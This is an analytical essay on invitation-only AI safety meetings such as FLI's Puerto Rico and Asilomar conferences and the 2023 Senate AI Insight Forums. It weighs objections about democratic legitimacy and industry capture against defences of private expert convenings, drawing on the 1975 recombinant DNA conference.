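# Closed, elite and invitation-only meetings in AI safety: the objections and the defence

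## The meetings in dispute and the ways they were closed

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Since 2015, its researchers and the executives, donors and officials they hope to persuade have reached much of their agreement at invitation-only meetings. The best known are two conferences held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The first was in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and the second at Asilomar, on the California coast, in January 2017. Other hosts have since held similar meetings. The US Senate heard technology executives behind closed doors in 2023, and King Charles III received leaders of the AI industry at a country house in Scotland in September 2026.

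Critics say that experts used closed meetings to settle questions that belonged to the public, and that companies and billionaires helped shape the rules for their own conduct. They also say that the organisers left out ethics researchers, workers and most countries, and that a narrow circle then treated its own agreement as evidence. Defenders reply that rivals, officials and researchers admit doubts and offer concessions only in small groups where nobody can quote them. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles*, a short note on the institute's work, describes its conferences as "invite-only" and credits meetings of experts with improving "common understanding".

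Both sides call these meetings closed, and they often mean different things by it.

### Four ways to close a meeting

A convening is a meeting whose organiser chooses the participants and the agenda, usually to reach a shared position. The organiser can close it in at least four ways. The first is to admit only invited people, who often do not include reporters. The second is to keep the guest list private, so that outsiders cannot tell who took part or what interests they had in the outcome. The third is to bar participants from repeating who said what. The fourth is to let only a few people draft the result, which is often a consensus statement, a text that the organiser publishes as the shared view of the participants. Whoever writes the first version largely decides what everyone else will argue about.

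An organiser can set each of these separately. At Asilomar, FLI admitted only invited guests but afterwards put the participants' names and most of their talks online. In January 2026 FLI gathered about ninety people, including church leaders, trade unionists and conservative academics, in a New Orleans hotel to agree on a political platform, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. According to Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room, and the list of attendees was still private in March. The secrecy was incomplete, though, since the event site, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), carries dozens of participants' biographies beside the draft principles. Nor was the drafting limited to attendees. Randi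 Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the text although she could not attend.

The Chatham House Rule, named after a London institute of international affairs, is a standard rule for attribution. In Chatham House's wording, participants "are free to use the information received", but they may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of a speaker or any other participant. Any group may adopt the Rule, for all or part of a meeting. Chatham House normally holds its own events on the record and invokes the Rule only occasionally. When it considers the Rule too weak, it can hold an event "off the record" instead.

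FLI announced "Chatham House Rules" for its Puerto Rico conference but defined them differently from Chatham House. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". Chatham House's own rule would have let a participant write that somebody at the meeting expected human-level AI within twenty years, but under FLI's version the participant would first have had to ask that person.

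So FLI was stricter than the Chatham House Rule about disclosing what was said, but more relaxed about disclosing who attended. It published a participant list and a captioned group photograph, whereas that rule, read literally, forbids participants to disclose who else was there. Outsiders trying to check a meeting held under the Chatham House Rule can learn what was argued, but can't easily see whose interests lay behind the arguments. At FLI's meeting they could see who had come, but heard only the arguments that each speaker chose to share.

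### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not announce its first conference until it was over. From 2 to 5 January 2015, some eighty people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with no media present, to identify research that might secure the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. Funding and organisational support came from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, from FLI itself, and from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. FLI's booklet of biographies for the meeting, *The Future of AI* (2015), describes Tallinn as a co-founder of the other two sponsors, FLI and CSER. It also says he gave money to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Both institutes study the dangers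 of advanced AI, and both sent people to the meeting.

Five of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee came from industry: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the three founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind; Peter Norvig of Google; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Google had bought DeepMind a year earlier, so four of the five worked for one company. The other six members were academics, including Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had co-founded FLI.

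A typical session lasted three hours, with a few twenty-minute talks and then a panel, and after lunch there were two hours of "free play/breakout sessions on the beach". Saturday afternoon covered the economics of automation, and Sunday morning covered when and how anyone might build human-level AI. On Sunday afternoon the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Bart Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine able to improve itself would soon far surpass human abilities. The last morning covered law and ethics. One question for that session was how to improve legislation "to best protect the AI industry and consumers", and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, was on the panel.

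The caption to the group photograph lists nearly eighty names. According to the booklet and the programme, at least ten of these people worked at Google or DeepMind, and nine at the two institutes in Oxford and Berkeley. Professors of computer science were another large group, including Richard Sutton, Tom Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich. A hedge-fund partner and the chief scientist of a venture capital firm also attended. Fewer people came from ethics and law. They included Wendell Wallach and James Moor, who had written on machine and computer ethics for years; Heather Roff, who worked on autonomous weapons; and David Vladeck, who had recently run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission.

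The record of who came is good, though slightly inconsistent. The writer Sam Harris and Tesla's JB Straubel appear in the photograph but not in the booklet. Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, and Betsy Masiello, a policy manager at Google, are in the booklet but not in the photograph. Norvig and Horvitz, who sat on the committee, appear in neither.

Outsiders learned less about what the participants said. Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) reports that most speakers posted their talks, and the programme links to slides for thirteen of the seventeen. The four without linked slides are Hassabis, Musk, Vladeck and the law professor Ryan Calo, who may not have used any. The programme has no links for the panels or the beach sessions, where people presumably disagreed with one another.

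The meeting's public product was an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", together with a longer document on research priorities. The letter went out with a long list of researchers' signatures. Two notices from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) give a partial record of the drafting. One, a staff notice, records that an institute researcher, an "invited participant", signed the letter, which had "circulated at the conference". The other lists a researcher as an organiser of the conference and the author of its technical agenda, and links to the priorities document, so at least one organiser also wrote part of what the meeting produced.

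On 15 January, within ten days of the last session, CSER (2015) announced that Musk, one of its advisers, had given $10 million for a programme of research grants, which FLI would administer. Most of the money was for technical work on AI, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, FLI then issued a call for proposals.

Musk tied the gift to the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement, published by Robohub as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. He had held that view before the three-day conference in San Juan. In November 2014 he spent a dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house insisting that AI was dangerous, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018).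 The conference and the letter allowed him to cite researchers who shared his concern and gave him a programme to fund.

### Asilomar, January 2017

Two years later FLI held a larger meeting at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, where geneticists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of their work. It began with a two-day workshop for the institute's grant recipients, and the main conference followed from 6 to 8 January. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the sponsors as Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and an academic research centre. All seven members of the scientific committee had served on the committee for the Puerto Rico meeting.

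The guests were more powerful this time. Larry Page and Eric Schmidt came from Google, and Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever from OpenAI, which was barely a year old. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, gave talks. A few guests came from outside business and computer science. The heads of the American Civil Liberties Union and of Human Rights Watch's arms division joined a policy panel with officials from a US intelligence research agency and a UN institute.

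In *Getting democracy wrong*, the fullest scholarly critique of the meeting, Blue and Hogan (2024) say that over a thousand people attended. That must be a slip, since Conn's page names about 140 people in the group photograph and sixteen more who missed the photo. Blue and Hogan also list Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, among those conspicuously absent, but the caption places her in the seated row. Their larger complaint, that people outside the invited circle had no part in setting the agenda, does not depend on either point.

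FLI wanted the conference to find out whether AI researchers shared a vision for their field and, if they did, to write it down. The account in Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) allows one to follow the drafting step by step:

1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. By looking for overlaps they condensed it into a draft set of principles.
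2. Before the meeting they surveyed the people who were going to attend, asking for improvements and for further principles, and revised the list heavily in the light of the replies.
3. At Asilomar, small breakout groups went through the revised list. They wrote some new principles, reworded others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one.
4. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle.
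5. They kept those with the support of at least 90% of participants. Twenty-three survived.

The participants had real influence over the wording, more than if they had simply been handed a finished letter, but only at particular moments. The organisers chose the guests, wrote the first list, revised it after the advance survey and conducted the vote. Time for face-to-face discussion was also short. The programme set aside two hours for breakout sessions on Friday and two on Saturday, and it did not reserve all of that time for the principles.

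A threshold of 90% also favours sentences that people can accept for different reasons. One principle says that, without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The computer scientist Dan Weld signed the list and agreed with that principle as a matter of scientific caution. But he told FLI that "this principle bothers me", because he took it to hint that superhuman AI was close, and he thought job losses far more pressing. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes the ethicist Patrick Lin, who attended, calling the meeting a "standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity", which helps explain why the wording was hard to settle.

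Afterwards FLI published the participants' biographies, the programme, the principles and an account of how the principles came about. Under what it called the "FrieNDA", a pun on the non-disclosure agreement, it posted videos and slides of talks and panels only with the speaker's approval, though it expected to post almost everything eventually. One can still watch the panel at which nine speakers took turns to say whether superintelligence was possible. Eight said yes, and when Musk said no, Metz reported, the room laughed because everybody knew he believed the opposite. Blue and Hogan slightly overstate what was published when they write that all the talks are available, since the programme has no slides or video for Roff's talk, for example.

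Most of the gaps concern the drafting of the principles. FLI's account omits the level of support for individual principles, the versions that lost, and the number of people who answered the final survey. The programme has no notes or recordings from the breakout sessions. An outsider can therefore hear what Musk thought about superintelligence but cannot find out which principles nearly failed or why people opposed them.

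The wider public could take part once the principles had been written. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened an online forum, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, where moderators could reject comments they did not find constructive. FLI also invited people to sign the principles, and its page with the final text, *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), shows 5,720 signatures.

### The main meetings compared

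Later hosts combined the four kinds of closure in other ways. At the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, the declaration was left to governments, and Fortune (2023) described it as a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals". The New Delhi summit of February 2026 included civil society and researchers alongside governments and industry, according to Keating (2026) in *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India*. The king's meeting at Dumfries House that September was small again, with about thirty guests according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. Chan (2026), in *The king and AI*, could report the king's opening remarks and the names of several guests. Stan (2026), in *We will not lose control of our destiny*, noted that the meeting ended without commitments.

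| Meeting and host | Attendance | Guest list | Attribution | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, January 2015 (FLI) | By invitation, no media | Published afterwards, with small gaps | Nothing shared without the speaker's permission | An organiser wrote the technical agenda; the open letter circulated at the meeting |
| Asilomar, January 2017 (FLI) | By invitation | Published afterwards | Videos and slides with the speaker's approval | Organisers wrote the draft; participants amended it and voted |
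| Bletchley Park, November 2023 (British government) | By invitation | Published | Public speeches, closed round tables | Governments negotiated the declaration |
| New Orleans, January 2026 (FLI) | By invitation, AI industry excluded | Officially private; biographies on the event site | Chatham House Rule | FLI wrote the preamble; at least 94% of attendees approved each position |
| New Delhi, February 2026 (Indian government) | Governments, industry, civil society and researchers | Speakers public | Public speeches | Governments |
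| Dumfries House, September 2026 (King Charles III) | By invitation, about 30 industry figures | Some names public | King's opening remarks public | No joint commitments |

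## The objection that experts settled public questions in private

One complaint about closed expert meetings does not depend on the experts being wrong. It concerns who had the right to decide, and it goes as follows:

1. What risks a society should accept from a technology is a political question. Experts can estimate how likely an accident is, but their estimate does not settle whether the benefits justify the risk or who should bear the loss.
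2. The people who will live with the answer to a political question should share in framing it, that is, in deciding which risks and which options are up for discussion.
3. When experts meet behind closed doors and then publish principles, they fix the framing before anyone else can take part.
4. Their principles therefore lack legitimacy, even if every technical judgement behind them is sound.

The first premise is hard to deny, but the third needs evidence. The conclusion also requires a premise missing from the list, that somebody with power acts on what the members announce. Otherwise they have only met in private and announced their opinions, as any club may, and have not taken over a public decision. Each case therefore depends on how far the meeting narrowed the later debate and who acted on the result.

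Critics argued against the Asilomar model, in which experts meet privately, agree principles for their own field and then present them to the public. The model is named after the 1975 geneticists' conference.

### The 1975 conference on recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues joined DNA from a monkey virus that causes cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. Biologists call such combinations recombinant DNA. The next step was to put the new molecule back into the bacterium. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, told Berg that this worried him, and Berg put the experiment on hold after talking to colleagues. The following year Herbert Boyer described a far easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. His audience voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy formed a committee under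 Berg. In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments until scientists could meet to assess them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had sent people to FLI's Puerto Rico conference, later commissioned a history of the Asilomar conference for lessons on preparing for advanced AI. In that history, *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) found that everybody observed the moratorium, even scientists who disagreed with it.

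About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, came to Asilomar in February 1975. Green, in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, recalls being one of five invited non-scientists, while the lawyer Alexander Capron counted four, including himself. Reporters also came. In an article excerpted as Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), Capron describes the non-scientists' job as making the scientists aware of how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. According to Grace, a talk on legal liability on the last evening frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day.

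The organisers had not meant to hold a vote, because they expected no consensus and preferred to present the report as their own. The participants insisted on one and approved the recommendations overwhelmingly, though James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, voted against. The organisers then edited the text again, and some participants disliked the changes.

The recommendations ended the moratorium and matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment. Containment could be physical, using barriers and laboratory procedure, or biological, using strains that in theory could not survive outside the laboratory. Scientists were to put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines and made them a condition of funding. Companies also followed them voluntarily.

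All of this concerned laboratory safety. The organisers had deliberately kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore believe the conference succeeded because of this restriction.

Senator Edward Kennedy disagreed. In remarks quoted by Hurlbut (2019), he said the issues went "far beyond" the scientists' technical competence: "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The charge of privacy is a little unfair, since journalists were in the room. Berg thought their presence was important because it kept the conference from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists". FLI's Puerto Rico conference, which admitted no media, was more closed in that respect. But reporters can only watch, and Kennedy's objection that people outside the field had no part in the decision was largely true.

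### Second thoughts about the model

In February 2000 Capron brought many of the original organisers back to Asilomar to ask whether their method was still useful. Davatelis (1999), a former biotechnology officer at the US State Department, had objected to the plan because the new meeting, too, would be an "invitational gathering". He wanted it to be shown live on the internet and for the public to be able to email questions.

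About fifty people came, this time including philosophers, historians, ethicists and officials. They issued no formal statement, according to *Genetic researchers cite specter of profits* (Krieger, 2000), so their conclusions are known only from accounts of the discussion. In Blue and Hogan's summary, the participants agreed that the 1975 model no longer fitted. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and the quarrels over genetically modified food in the 1990s had shown that assurances about containment did not answer people's worries about commerce and ethics. Many scientists also now had money at stake. Krieger quotes Maxine Singer, an organiser of the 1975 meeting: "We did not foresee the emergence of venture capital". The participants concluded that later meetings should include a wider range of values and expertise.

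Inviting more people does not by itself meet the objection, since somebody else may still have written the agenda. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and democracy, made this point with Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut in *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology. They wrote it in 2015, when the US academies were planning a summit on CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes. They argue that scientists first narrow the question to the risks they know best, then expect the public to defer to them on those risks and blame ignorance when people raise larger questions. Yet studies of technical controversies have repeatedly found that opponents understood the science well enough and had different ideas about how to live with it.

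The main example is genetically modified crops. The scientists of 1975 did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. They also left out patents, farmers' livelihoods and food security. All of these issues later resurfaced in boycotts, lawsuits, wrecked test plots and a case at the World Trade Organization.

Jasanoff and her co-authors are also critical of the usual remedies. They argue that citizen juries and public consultations mostly happen once, on terms that experts have already set. They want societies to revisit the framing repeatedly as experience accumulates, and to keep open the option of refusing a technology. Germany's national Ethics Council seriously considered refusal in 2011, when eleven members recommended a complete ban on the genetic testing of embryos before implantation but were outvoted by thirteen.

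Hurlbut, a historian of science, has since argued in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that scientific self-regulation may win public acquiescence in the short run, but "ultimately it has engendered reactive distrust". Shobita Parthasarathy, who directs a science policy programme at the University of Michigan, made a similar case that month. Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) quotes her as writing that the 1975 Asilomar conference "reinforced the idea that only those with relevant scientific expertise should guide regulations". She also sees a motive, telling the BBC that by showing they could spot a problem, scientists were in effect telling everyone else "we don't need external people engaged to tell us what to do". Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (2025) reports that a few weeks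 later, at a session on who is in the room when people talk about AI, she attributed the conference's narrow agenda to the fact that only scientists attended. That is not quite accurate, since lawyers attended too, but Capron's memory of his own role suggests that they were there to sharpen the discussion of safety, not to widen it.

The claim about distrust is the weakest part of the case. Davatelis cites a poll from the late 1990s in which 65% of Swedes but only 14% of Americans considered genetically modified food a risk. Self-regulation on the Asilomar model was most firmly established in the United States, so if it bred distrust, Americans should have been the more suspicious. Davatelis points instead to mad cow disease and other food scares in Europe. A critic could answer that Europeans distrusted a settlement in which they had played little part. The history of modified crops does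 show that questions left off an agenda can return, but it is much less certain that a broader meeting in 1975 would have prevented the dispute.

### The argument applied to AI

Blue and Hogan applied the argument to FLI's 2017 conference and the 23 principles it produced. They argue, among other things, that FLI used the format to set a longtermist agenda. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and people who hold it usually give great weight to existential risk. Blue and Hogan argue that FLI drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as surveillance and discrimination, by gathering eminent people to endorse principles on superintelligence.

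The wording of the principles supports this only in part. Five of the 23 come under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Thirteen come under "Ethics and Values", including privacy, liberty, shared prosperity and the right to an explanation when a court relies on an automated system. FLI's later use of the list is better evidence. In March 2023 it called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In its letter, FLI cited the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar principles and singled out the twentieth, under which advanced AI should be planned for carefully because it might profoundly change the course of life on Earth. Guests at an invitation-only conference had approved that principle six years earlier, and FLI now presented it to the public as settled.

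Blue and Hogan also accuse FLI of restricting public engagement. Outsiders could read the principles and watch most of the talks, but they could not influence what the conference discussed. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, put the number of participants at 150, far fewer than Blue and Hogan supposed.

The principles support this second charge fairly well. The Future of Life Institute was looking for "the AI community's" shared vision. The ninth principle gives the designers and builders of advanced AI a "responsibility and opportunity" to shape its moral implications, and the third is about exchange between researchers and policy-makers. Everyone else appears mainly as a beneficiary or a source of data. No principle gives the public a say in whether somebody should build a particular system. The last one comes closest, since it would allow superintelligence only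 in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals", but it doesn't specify who would find out what those ideals are.

The comparison with 1975 is awkward for FLI because the biologists wrote rules for their own laboratories, on hazards they knew more about than anybody else. FLI's guests voted on the distribution of wealth, arms races and the health of civic life, where a professor of machine learning has no special authority. Berg and Baltimore, the model's best-known defenders, say that a conference of this kind suits scientific questions but works badly for others, such as the dispute over stem cells. By that standard, much of the 2017 list was unsuitable for such a conference. People in AI safety had some warning of this. Eighteen months earlier, Grace had listed "Decisions Controlled by Small Groups" among the features of the 1975 process that might have impeded good decisions, noting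 that the experts also stood to gain most if the research continued.

Blue and Hogan object to the procedure and also think longtermism is a mistake, but they don't separate the two complaints. A reader who believes existential risk deserves priority can still accept the objection to the procedure, and a fully public process might have arrived at the same priority.

### How well the replies hold up

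Defenders of the Asilomar model can point out that the 1975 conference worked. Scientists obeyed the moratorium, funders enforced the guidelines, and laboratory practice improved while many newcomers with no training in handling microbes were entering the field. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer reported that biologists had carried out "literally millions of experiments" without a documented hazard to public health (Berg, 1995).

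The absence of disasters does not show that the safeguards worked, because there would also have been none if there had been little to guard against. Berg and Singer themselves accept the second explanation, and Grace agrees that the dangers were probably close to non-existent. She adds that the specially weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed. One can still be fairly confident that the conference improved laboratory safety in general. In any case, a good safety record does not answer the fourth step of the objection, which allows that the experts may have been technically right.

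Lewis (2009) defends the organisers. If they had opened the conference to more people and more issues, he argues, they would never have settled the safety question, and biotechnology "might have been stillborn". The other issues were hard because people's interests and values differed, and laboratory data would not have changed that. But Lewis also wonders whether a parallel series of discussions, with more people and broader questions, might have softened the later conflict. That is close to what the critics want, because the technical meeting would stay small but its participants would not have the final say on other issues.

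Another reply is that publication invites debate, so a private meeting only starts the public conversation. Events after the 1975 conference partly support this. The council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own ban on the research and then created a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. So the biologists had not settled the matter, although the board still supervised laboratory work, the issue the biologists had chosen to address.

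The gene-editing summit that Jasanoff and her colleagues criticised is a better example. Finneran (2019) wrote in *Governance and the Human Genome* that its organisers "listened" by bringing in speakers from many disciplines and countries, opening the meeting to the public and broadcasting it online. Finneran edited the magazine that had published the criticism, so he may have been inclined to give it credit. Timing also mattered, because the academies had announced their plan in May 2015, months before the meeting, when critics could still affect it. FLI announced its Puerto Rico conference only after it was over.

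Bill Hibbard's case shows how little debate can achieve after the text is final. He had written on AI safety and ethics and attended the Puerto Rico conference, but FLI did not invite him to Asilomar. Two weeks after FLI described how it had produced the principles, Hibbard (2017) objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that they required transparency only when an AI system caused harm or took part in a judicial decision. Developers did not have to disclose what their systems were for or how they worked. Without that disclosure, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret vague principles fairly. He would have made this case at Asilomar had he been invited. By then he could only sign the list as it stood or refuse, and he refused. The published principles still have only the two narrow requirements.

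The remaining reply is that voluntary principles bind nobody, so there was no decision for FLI's guests to take from the public. Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) concedes that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations", but it also announces that a legislature had just adopted them.

The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a resolution known as ACR 215, expressed support for the principles as guiding values for the development of AI "and of related public policy". More than sixty Assembly members co-authored it, and neither house recorded a vote against it. The four hearings listed in CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) lasted about an hour in total, or less than three minutes per principle.

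In 2023 members of the Assembly introduced a resolution nearly identical to the 2018 one. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), recommended using the principles when making policy on matters such as facial recognition and automated decisions. No organisation had registered support or opposition, and the Assembly passed the resolution by 74 votes to none. The legislative record, California Legislature's *Relative to the 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), ends with the resolution's referral to a Senate committee, so California adopted only the 2018 resolution.

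The resolution gives the Asilomar principles some democratic backing, because elected representatives considered them in public and were free to reject them. But the legislators endorsed all 23 as a package, under the name of the conference, and nothing in the resolution suggests that they considered alternatives. As the third premise predicts, the private meeting framed the principles and the public body ratified them. Still, the resolution had little practical effect. The NIH could withhold money from a laboratory that ignored its guidelines, whereas a Californian company that ignores the principles faces no penalty under the resolution. The objection therefore applies to the 2017 conference, but with much less force than to the 1975 one.

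The weakness of the principles is also a poor defence because it makes them less useful. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the original conference with its fiftieth-anniversary successor. The biologists of 1975 committed themselves to specific restraints, which the NIH could turn into rules. In 2025 some 300 people from 25 countries, including artists, social scientists and members of indigenous organisations, produced 27 "entreaties" on biotechnology. Each needed the support of only 10% of participants, whereas FLI had required 90% for its principles. The entreaties reflect disagreement more accurately than a single consensus text might have, but they are requests to other people, and the signatories made no commitments of their own.

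The two meetings differed in more than openness. The first also had a single narrow question and a funder ready to act on the answer, so the comparison does not by itself show that openness weakens commitment. FLI's conference does not fit that pattern, since it had a small circle of guests and still produced principles that commit a signatory to very little that anyone could check.

### "Strong public buy-in"

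FLI has since given the public a larger role, at least in principle. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". By April 2026, FLI listed 106,385 signatures on the statement, compared with 5,720 on the Asilomar principles.

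With its second condition, the 2025 statement concedes a good deal to the critics. In 2017 FLI's guests agreed on the terms under which developers might build superintelligence. Under the 2025 statement, the public could refuse it even if there were a scientific consensus on safety. Jasanoff and her colleagues had asked for the same option for gene editing.

The public's role in the framing is less clear. Signatories can only accept or reject FLI's wording, as Hibbard could in 2017. The one-sentence demand does not specify whether a vote, an act of a legislature or an opinion poll would count as buy-in, and "buy-in" might mean only assent to a plan that experts had already drawn up. In October 2025 FLI publicised a survey in which three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI, preferring oversight like that of medicines to self-regulation by industry. Such a survey is evidence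 of what people want, but respondents can choose only among the options its designers offer.

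## The objection that companies wrote rules for themselves

Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, came to think that its method would work only for a limited time. In a 2008 *Nature* essay on whether a similar meeting could resolve newer controversies, he advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out with the wider public, as early as possible, how to regulate a new technology. He warned that once corporate scientists dominate the research, "it will simply be too late".

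Blue and Hogan quote this warning to criticize FLI. They write that publicly funded researchers led the 1975 conference, whereas wealthy people and technology institutions with a financial interest in AI coordinated the 2017 conference. They conclude that FLI's process strengthened the industry's control over the rules for AI.

The contrast is real, but Blue and Hogan exaggerate it. They note that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose work helped prompt the 1975 conference, later received the first biotechnology patent. They also say that much of the 2017 programme dealt with "ways to circumvent regulation", but the session description they quote is about making laws and treaties "more fair, ethical, and efficient" and helping them keep pace with AI. Berg's warning was about a whole field of research. If he was right, FLI could not have solved the problem by leaving Google and OpenAI off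 the guest list, because those companies would still have employed many of the leading researchers.

### Presence, over-representation and influence

Capture occurs when parties shape the rules meant to restrain them. Critics of closed meetings often infer capture from a guest list, but this combines three separate claims: that companies were present, that they were over-represented, and that they changed the outcome.

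A list of names is enough to prove that companies were at a meeting, but proving that they were over-represented is harder because it requires a count and some idea of what a fair share would have been. Even a careful count of seats can mislead, since one famous chief executive may get more attention than five professors.

A critic needs evidence that the rule would have been different without the companies to show that they changed the outcome. Successive drafts would help, as would testimony from the people who wrote them. The companies' approval of the result is not enough, because they may have liked it for the same reasons as everybody else.

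Organisers of closed meetings often publish the names of those who attended but not the drafts. Outsiders can then tell that companies took part, but not whether they changed anything. A company that behaved well cannot prove it either.

### The Senate forums of 2023

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, said that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a subject as difficult as AI. Between September and December he and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, held nine private "AI Insight Forums". Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, recorded who attended each forum and interviewed many of the guests afterwards.

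The first forum, on 13 September, had 22 guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. About 60% of the guests were well-known figures from large technology companies. More than 65 senators attended but could not ask questions, and the organisers kept out the press and the public. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reports that each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice.

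Two senators who wanted to break up the largest technology companies objected. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that if billionaires wanted to lobby for rules protecting their near-monopolies, "they can do that out in public, not behind closed doors". The Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) also quotes her describing the alternative of an ordinary hearing, where witnesses sometimes testify under oath and senators can ask tough questions. Josh Hawley, a Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He thought the companies were doing what they had done with social media, when they offered to tell Congress how to regulate them and described the rules that suited them best.

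Warren also complained that the companies could lobby "without anybody to push back against them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*. This was not quite fair, because the guests also included the president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation; the civil rights leader Maya Wiley; and Deborah Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms. The companies also disagreed with one another about licensing AI systems, which the head of IBM opposed and other companies favoured. A participant told Jalonick and O'Brien this anonymously because of the forum's rules.

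But neither these people nor the senators could cross-examine a chief executive. Privacy could at least have let senators ask basic questions without looking ignorant on television. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* points out that executives' prepared speeches did little to serve that purpose. The Senate therefore gave up public scrutiny at the first forum without gaining a chance to question executives in private.

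Schumer defended the guests as "a very balanced group" in his opening remarks, published as *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*. He said Congress needed both the people who build AI systems and sceptics from the unions, the civil rights movement and the industry itself. Other critics of big business accepted the format. Bernie Sanders saw no harm in an exchange of ideas, and Ted Cruz said that elected members could hear everyone and make up their own minds. Todd Young, one of the hosts, asked who was missing from the list. Hawley replied, in effect, that the extra guests were there for appearances.

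The later forums were better balanced. By Miller's count, 108 people took part in the first six, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities. Thirteen of the 127 participants in the first seven forums represented unions. Five of them attended the workforce session, where they made up a third of the guests. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who attended the fourth forum, had been unhappy with the balance of the first but was glad that later sessions included more diverse voices.

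Her own session shows why seats are an imperfect measure. Industry had a seemingly reasonable seven of the sixteen guests, but several attendees told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of the two hours. A labour leader answered him, pointing out that the technology had also been used to watch workers and identify protesters. Dominique Harrison, who works on racial equity, wanted to say more about how banks' algorithms disadvantage communities of color, but ran out of time.

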